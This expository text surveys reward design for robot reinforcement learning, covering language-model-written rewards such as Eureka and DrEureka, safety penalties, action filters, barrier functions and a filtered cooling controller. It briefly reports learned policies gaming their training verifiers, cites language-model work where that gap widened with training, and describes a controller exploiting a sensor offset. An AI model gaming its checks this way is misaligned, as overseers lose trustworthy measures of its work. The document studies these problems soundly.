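Much of the trial and error in reward design is repetitive, and a language model can take over a large part of it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot task and a short description of the goal, then ran a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions as Python code.
2. A program trains a policy in the simulator with each candidate.
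3. The program scores every policy by a separate measure of the task, such as whether the robot succeeded, and keeps the reward behind the best one.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, along with a log of how the score and each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for up to 400 reward functions per task. When they sent back only the task score, without the log of the separate reward terms, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

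The final rewards matched or beat rewards written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. In a further test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and typed comments, which replaced the score and the log. The resulting robot ran a little slower, with a steadier gait. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the robot produced by the automatic search, so the automatic score had left out something people cared about.

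### Asking for safety terms

A year later the same group tried the method on a real robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) wanted a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to run forward at 2 metres per second. They added a safety instruction to the prompt, telling the language model that the policy would run on a real robot and asking for a level torso at a height of 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their range.

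GPT-4 responded with a reward that multiplies five terms, each between 0 and 1:

reward = e^(−|v − 2|) × e^(−5|h − 0.34|) × e^(−5g) × J × e^(−0.1Δa)

Here v is the forward speed, h is the height of the torso, g measures its tilt, and Δa is the change in the command since the previous step. J is 0 if any joint is outside its range and 1 otherwise, so a robot that breaks a joint limit earns nothing on that step. This limit needs no penalty weight. A torso 14 centimetres too low halves the reward, and a tilt of 10 degrees removes more than half of it. Speeding up from 1.70 to 1.83 metres per second only raises the first term from 0.74 to 0.84.

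Without the safety instruction, the search ended with a different reward:

reward = e^(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25Δa − 0.25ω

where ω is how fast the body rotates. This reward still contains two penalties, but neither depends on the height of the torso, its tilt or the joint limits.

| | With the safety instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in the simulator | 1.70 m/s | 1.83 m/s |
| Speed on the real robot | 1.21 m/s | 0 |
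| Behaviour | Walked on the real robot | Dragged its hip and three feet in the simulator, fell on its face at the real starting line |

This is a clear case of a reward that looked better in simulation and failed on the robot. But the experiment compares only two reward functions, and they differ in their whole form, so it can't show which of the safety terms mattered. It supports asking for good posture and smooth movement, but because neither reward has a torque penalty, it doesn't test whether a language model can write a reward that protects a motor.

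The safety terms also weren't enough to make the real robot match the intended speed. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 choose ranges for friction, mass and other properties of the simulated robot, then trained new policies while varying the properties within those ranges. With the same reward, the average real speed rose from 1.21 to 1.66 metres per second. A policy trained with a human-written reward and human-chosen ranges reached 1.32.

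### Why simulated success selects against penalties

Ma and colleagues point out that a robot can often raise its simulated score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that keeps the highest-scoring rewards therefore tends to discard those with safety terms, such as a torque penalty.

The score for the running task was e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25) per step, summed over the run, where v is the speed in metres per second. At a steady 1.70 metres per second, the score is about 0.70 per step, and at 1.83 it is about 0.89. If both rewards had been candidates in the same search, the program would have kept the higher-scoring one, which made the real robot fall over.

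A penalty survives this kind of selection if it improves the simulated score. Falling over in the simulator stops the robot from moving forward, so a term that discourages falling will usually help. Smoothness penalties may help the robot learn, which could be why two penalties remained in the reward written without the safety instruction. In a simulator that doesn't model gear wear, a penalty that only prevents wear at best leaves the score unchanged. If it slows the robot down, the search will favour a reward without it.

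The safety instruction changes which rewards GPT-4 proposes, but *DrEureka* still ranked the candidates by speed alone. Even if all 16 candidates contain safety terms, this ranking may favour the one with the weakest terms. One remedy is to subtract torque from the score, but then someone has to choose its weight, which is the problem the designer started with. Another is to reject every candidate whose policy exceeds a torque limit before ranking the rest, which works like a budget.

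Revision can also strengthen a penalty. In a second task, the Go1 had to balance on a yoga ball, and GPT-4's first reward subtracted 0.1 times the change in the robot's commands. Given the training log, GPT-4 raised that weight to 0.5 and changed the reward for height, and the average simulated score rose from about 116 to 408. The final reward used a weight of 1. People had also guided the penalties in this task. In the prompt, they warned that fast or jittery actions might burn out the motors, asked for small weights on penalties for such actions, and suggested about 0.00001 for torque. The final reward had no torque term.

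### Success and safety as separate measurements

A small, unreviewed student project at Stanford measured task success and physical safety separately, using a simulated robot arm. GPT-4o wrote rewards for sliding an object to a target and for picking one up and placing it. The students compared its first attempt with a reward produced by Eureka-style refinement. They defined *alignment* as the correlation between a run's total reward and whether the run succeeded. For safety, they counted how often the arm's commands were too large or changed too abruptly (jerk).

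| Task | Reward | Success | Alignment | Commands too large | Too much jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | First attempt | 14% | 0.28 | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Sliding | Refined | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Sliding | With physical penalties | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Picking and placing | First attempt | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Picking and placing | Refined | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
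| Picking and placing | With physical penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |

The first sliding reward penalized the object's distance from the target and added a small penalty for large commands, but it gave no bonus for arriving, so an object that stopped just short earned nearly as much as one that reached the target. Refinement mostly fixed this and reduced the share of oversized commands, but jerk violations rose by more than half. A designer who checked only success and alignment would have missed that the arm was moving more roughly.

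The physical penalties subtracted the squared excess over a threshold for command size, jerk and a few other quantities. On the sliding task, a weight of 1 made the motion much gentler with almost no loss of success, but with a weight of 10 the arm never succeeded. On the other task, even a weight of 1 was too high: the arm almost never succeeded, and it gave oversized commands more often than before. The alignment of 0.99 there means only that the few successful runs scored higher than the failures.

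The students tested each policy in 100 simulated runs, enough to distinguish 14% from 64% but not 62% from 64%. They had no realistic force readings, so even their safety figures are proxies. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, likewise finds that, in larger benchmarks with a separate safety check, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

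### Machine-written rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems have better ways to search for rewards, but many still choose them by how well the robot does the task in simulation. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and uses earlier results to decide which branch to extend, though it still has to train a policy for each new candidate. The method in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) trains briefly with each reward, gives the language model a diagnosis, and stops revising once the success rate passes a threshold. Its safety checks protect the computer by running the generated code in a restricted environment, but they don't cover forces on a robot.

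*Hyperagents* (2026) has agents write rewards for a simulated Unitree Go2. In one test, the robot has to raise its torso as high as possible, which requires crouching and jumping. The score measures height, so if a penalty on hard landings had any effect, it would probably lower the score.

Some recent rewards written by language models include penalties. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reward for a Go1 robot recovering from pushes, with terms for torque, jerky commands and fast rotation, and a penalty of 20 for falling. An upright robot earns about 4.7 per step from the posture and survival terms, so the fall penalty cancels roughly four steps of standing. As with the collision penalties for cars, most of the deterrent has to come from the reward the robot loses after it falls.

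A language model can also make penalties too heavy. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) describes a humanoid reward, written by Anthropic's model Claude, that multiplies the reward for speed by measures of posture and heading, and subtracts 8 if the run ends early. If an untrained humanoid stumbles forward at half a metre per second and both measures are 0.5, the speed term is worth about 0.4 per step, a twentieth of the penalty for ending the run early. The paper suggests that such a reward may give the robot too little encouragement to discover how to walk. A humanoid trained with a different reward, which added forward speed to the other terms, did walk.

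Robots can still earn high rewards while behaving strangely. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports on BIRD, a study that implemented 14 methods for revising rewards. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of a reference reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. An unnatural gait isn't necessarily harmful, though the robot that fell at the starting line also had one.

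Some recent work uses real robots before or during training. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), researchers recorded people operating a robot by remote control and checked whether each written reward scored successful runs above failed ones. Rewards written with the paper's method ranked pairs of runs correctly about 96.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a language model without it. This check avoids risking the robot on an untested policy. But a careful human operator won't strain the motors, so the recordings can't reveal that a reward lacks a torque penalty.

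*ENPIRE* (2026) lets coding agents train policies directly on real robots. The agents write a reward that only records success or failure. For inserting a pin, the reward uses camera images, the gripper's height and an estimate of force. The researchers set the physical limits separately from this reward by restricting where and how the robot may move, and any violation immediately fails the attempt and resets the robot. The review *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a project on four-legged robots in which coding agents edit the training code and launch experiments while people direct the research.

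### Scoring a policy with unseen verifiers

A search can exploit any score it uses for selection, so a more accurate score helps only up to a point. Wan and colleagues propose testing the finished policy with *verifiers* that had no part in its training. A verifier is anything that judges a robot's behaviour, such as a person, a rule about the final state or a trained neural network.

At regular points during training, the researcher takes the runs that the training verifier passed and gives them to a panel of other verifiers. The share that the panel rejects shows how far the policy has learned to satisfy its own verifier without doing the task. Wan and colleagues also suggest comparing the improvement between the first and last versions of the policy:

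confirmed share = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training verifier

If measured success rises from 20% to 90% on the training verifier but from 20% to 55% on the panel, the confirmed share is 35/70, or one half. A negative share means that the panel's score fell while the training score rose. The share becomes unstable when the training gain is small, so they recommend reporting both gains with it.

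Wan and colleagues report no robot experiment to support the proposal. They cite work on language models in which the gap between a weak verifier and an independent panel widened as training continued, and argue that the same should happen with robots.

How much a panel helps depends on what its members measure. A panel that checked only simulated speed would have passed the Go1 that fell. A posture check, or a person watching the video, would probably have rejected it, because its hip was already dragging in the simulator. No panel member can detect an overheated motor from simulated runs if the simulator doesn't compute temperature.

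### Has a bad penalty damaged a real robot?

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a missing or weak penalty led to damage to a real robot. The closest case is the Go1's fall at the starting line, which caused no reported damage. Ma and colleagues attribute the fall to a reward that included too little about safe movement.

The same paper describes worse behaviour with a different cause. In two further tests, the researchers kept the reward with the safety terms but gave GPT-4 poor guidance, or none, about how widely to vary the simulated robot's properties. In each test, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors. The same reward had produced a good walk with better ranges, so these faults are not evidence against the penalty.

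*SLAC* (2025) warns that a robot trained with no notion of safety could suffer irreversible damage, and adds hand-written penalties for large commands, sudden changes, collisions and excessive force before the robot learns on real hardware.

The lack of documented cases of damage doesn't show that weak penalties are harmless. On the Go1, the power cut-off tripped before anyone could find out how much the motors would withstand, and in the laboratory yoga ball tests a person held the robot on a leash. Researchers also have little reason to report a broken gearbox, and if a gear wears out after months of use under several policies, it would be hard to trace the wear to one term in one reward.

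## Robot arms whose joint limits are enforced outside the reward

A robot arm's manufacturer specifies how far each joint may turn and how fast it may move. There are also limits on acceleration and on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, because jerky motion shortens a joint's life. A designer can penalise a policy for exceeding these limits or put an action filter, like the voltage clipping on HL-3, between the policy and the arm.

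Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, compared the two approaches on a simulated seven-joint KUKA iiwa arm. The reward was joint speed, so the best policy swings every joint back and forth between its position limits as fast as possible. This test is demanding because getting the highest reward requires moving very close to the limits.

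They tried two penalties. The hard penalty set the reward to zero on any step where a joint exceeded a position or speed limit. The soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of either limit. Their own method let the policy choose only among accelerations that keep the arm within its limits. They trained each policy until it stopped improving and then ran it 1,000 times for five seconds each. In the table, a value of 1 is the limit.

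| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Runs with a violation | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe accelerations | 0.91 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Safe accelerations | 0.88 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

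Under the hard penalty, a step over the limit received zero reward but never a negative one, so a policy that overshot briefly at each end of its swing kept most of its reward. A negative reward or a multiplier method might have prevented more violations, but Kiemel and Kröger tested neither, so their results are weak evidence against penalties in general.

They attribute the low speeds to penalties distorting the goal by pushing the arm away from limits that it should approach. This explanation fits the soft penalty, which begins at half the limit, better than the hard one, which leaves the reward unchanged inside the limits. The soft penalty certainly slowed the arm a lot. At 20 decisions per second, choosing randomly among the safe accelerations gave an average speed of 0.43, almost as fast as the policy trained with the soft penalty.

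With safe accelerations, training took about 49,000 runs at 240 decisions per second and 107,000 runs at 20. A run contains 1,200 decisions at the higher rate and 100 at the lower, so training took about 59 million decisions at the higher rate and 11 million at the lower. Kiemel and Kröger don't report how long training took with penalties, so the study doesn't show whether restricting the accelerations speeds up learning.

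### Calculating the safe range

Before each decision, the method calculates the lowest and highest acceleration that each joint can safely have next. The policy outputs a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint, and the method converts it to an acceleration within that range:

a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 × (a_max − a_min)

Every output is therefore safe, even from an untrained policy.

The method calculates the highest acceleration that each of the four limits allows and uses the smallest of these as a_max. The position limit requires the most calculation. The highest acceleration it allows is the one after which the joint would stop exactly at the position limit if it then braked as hard as its acceleration and jerk limits permit.

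The policy can change the acceleration only at fixed times. The method therefore first calculates the braking as if the acceleration could change at any moment, then moves each change to a decision time and recalculates. This ensures that every later decision has at least one safe acceleration. By contrast, an existing motion library that assumes continuous control broke both the position and speed limits at ten decisions per second.

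### Safety layers, shields and barrier functions

A simplified example shows how a filter evaluates a command. Suppose a joint must not turn past 90 degrees and can brake at up to 200 degrees per second squared. It is at 70 degrees, moving at 60 degrees per second, and the policy commands it to accelerate at 200 degrees per second squared for the next tenth of a second.

That would bring the joint to 77 degrees at a speed of 80. It would still be within its limit, so a filter that checked only the next step would allow the command. But stopping from a speed v takes v²/(2 × 200) degrees, which is 16 degrees at this speed, so the joint could not stop before 93 degrees. The filter has to check that, after the step,

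position + v²/400 ≤ 90

The highest acceleration that passes is about 130. (This ignores the jerk limit and lets the joint come to rest between decisions.) What happens next depends on the method:

| Method | What it does with a command | Result for this joint |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Changes it to the nearest safe command | Accelerates at 130 |
| Shield | Blocks it and uses a fallback | Brakes at 200, if the fallback is full braking |
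| Barrier function | Limits how quickly the joint uses up its safety margin | Brakes at 14 or more |

Researchers don't always use these names consistently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "shield" for methods that work on a simplified model with a finite number of states. For the joint, such a model could be a grid of positions and speeds, with each cell marked safe or unsafe.

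A *barrier function*, h, is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition for a system that acts in steps:

h(next state) ≥ ρ h(present state)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. For the joint, h can be 90 minus the angle at which it could stop, which is now 90 − 79 = 11. With ρ = 0.5, at least 5.5 degrees must remain after the step, so the joint has to start braking gently. With ρ = 0, the joint may use up the whole margin at once, and the result is the same as for the safety layer.

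A fourth approach restricts the policy to motion along a surface on which the limit holds. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes this for a simulated arm playing air hockey, whose striker has to stay on the table. The policy chooses only directions tangent to the surface, much as a point stays on a sphere if its velocity is always tangent to it. Because the arm moves in small straight steps, it drifts slightly off the surface, and a correction term pulls it back. Small violations remain, and the designer has to know the arm's geometry.

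### Rewards derived from a verified model

The designer can also put a braking calculation into the reward. Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, took a formally verified model of a train protection system and used it to train a simulated road vehicle. According to the model, the vehicle must brake for a lower speed limit ahead once its distance to that limit is no more than

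S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

Here v is the current speed, d the lower limit, B the braking rate, A the maximum acceleration and ε the time between decisions. The first term is the distance needed to slow from v to d. The second term allows for one more interval of full acceleration before braking begins. In the simulator, A and B are 3 metres per second squared and ε is 0.1 seconds, so a vehicle slowing from 80 to 40 kilometres per hour must start braking 66 metres before the lower limit begins.

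Qian and Mitsch use software to turn the model's conditions into a number that is negative when an action breaks them, and they add it to the reward only then. The penalty therefore begins when the vehicle should have started to brake, before it is speeding. But the number mixes distances, speeds and accelerations, so they also rescaled parts of it by hand, which meant choosing weights again.

Some of the trained vehicles still broke the speed limit when the next limit was lower than the current one. The proof covers the model, but a policy trained with the resulting penalty can still give up some reward to go faster. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield. In *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) add a barrier function to the reward and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee safety either.

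### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter on a real arm has an advantage over a penalty computed in a simulator, because it checks each command against the arm's current position and speed. But it still needs a model to predict what the command will do. If the joint in the example can brake at only 150 instead of 200, the filter will still let it accelerate at 130, and the joint will stop at about 94 degrees. If the joint's sensor reads 5 degrees too low, the joint can stop as far as 95 degrees.

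Kiemel and Kröger's guarantee likewise depends on the arm following the commanded accelerations. They transferred a policy that balances a ball on a plate to a real KUKA arm, which is evidence that the method can run in real time. However, they measured violation rates in simulation. The method also does not cover torque limits and collisions, which depend on several joints at once.

More complicated machines may have no formula for the safe range. Oh and colleagues note that calculating it numerically and exactly becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. They therefore trained a neural network to judge which states are safe. They tested two filters based on this network on a simulated car that had to stay inside a wall and, in one task, avoid pillars.

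The first filter relied on the network's output and allowed some violations, though not as many as occurred with two methods that had no filter. The second simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came to rest safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. This works because a stopped car is safe and the simulator predicts its motion correctly. A fusion plasma has no safe stop, and a walking robot may fall if it stops in mid-stride.

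### Policies that rely on the filter

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn the limit. For example, the policy for the joint might learn to command full acceleration constantly, because the filter always brakes in time. If someone then removes the filter, the joint will pass 90 degrees at about 108 degrees per second. Adding a filter to a policy trained without one can also cause oscillation. According to Oh and colleagues, earlier studies found that such a policy may keep commanding the same unsafe action, and the repeated corrections make the machine oscillate.

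Oh and colleagues respond by using the same filter in training and in operation. They prove that a perfect filter, one that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged, then does not reduce long-run performance. With the filter in place, a policy can do anything a safe policy could do, and nothing else. If training finds the best policy under these conditions, it has also found the best safe policy. The policy doesn't need to have learned the limit, as long as the filter stays in place.

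The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts in a safe state and that the machine's behaviour doesn't change over time. An overcautious filter can still lower the return, but in the car experiments, policies trained with either filter did at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

Work from 2026 supports training with the filter. In *FAITH* (2026), where the filter is learned, return fell and safety dropped slightly when the researchers stopped training the policy through the filter. They suggest that the policy then proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made a good filter harder to learn. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same idea to robots in a competitive touchdown game. Each policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections by the filter, so an opponent has less to exploit. If the filter can't find a safe action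 close to the proposed one, a separate fallback policy takes over. However, the protection depends on the accuracy of the neural network used to assess which actions are safe.

Yang and colleagues instead train the policy to work without the filter. During simulated training, the filter uses a barrier function to correct unsafe actions, and an added reward term favours actions that need no correction. They then remove the filter, partly because a humanoid robot has little spare computing time and its sensor readings are imprecise. Without it, a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made an ordinary policy fail. This is good evidence that a policy can learn a limit from a filter, although without the filter nothing blocks an unsafe command on the real robot.

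### Operators' limits in a cooling trial

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) filtered the actions of a learned controller that ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at a university campus and at a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. The reward was minus the energy used. The researchers kept the operators' limits out of it because they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". Small violations of some limits were acceptable, but nobody could say how large the penalty for each should be.

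Every five minutes, the controller did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits on the settings themselves, such as the permitted range for a water temperature.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limited sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.
3. The controller discarded any combination predicted to break a limit, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
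4. It chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, except for 5% of the time, when it tried a promising but less certain one.

Fifteen minutes was too short for the limit on switching, which allowed a chiller to turn on and off no more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the controller had to check that the others could meet demand for that long. The researchers wrote fixed rules for this decision instead of having the networks make it.

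The building managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but they had never needed to write all their limits down. Some of the written limits conflicted, and the filter sometimes discarded every combination. Control then returned to the existing rule-based system. The same happened if a violation exceeded a set tolerance, or if the researchers or the building-management company, Trane, switched the learned controller off. An operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

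Luo and colleagues also found that the old system sometimes took actions that the written limits did not allow the new one to take. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. Ramirez and colleagues prefer this kind of visible change to retuning a weight.

Faulty sensors were harder to deal with. In one case, the limit for the supply water was 45 °F, and the sensor that checked it read 2 degrees lower than the sensor in the chiller. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47, which brought the supply sensor's reading to exactly 45. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction. But if the supply sensor was the faulty one, the water was really at 47, and the filter could not detect the violation.

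The learned controller and the old system ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. It kept the sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old system did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two live experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment. The results show that a learned controller can save energy on real equipment with its limits outside the reward, but neither site ran a controller with penalties for comparison.
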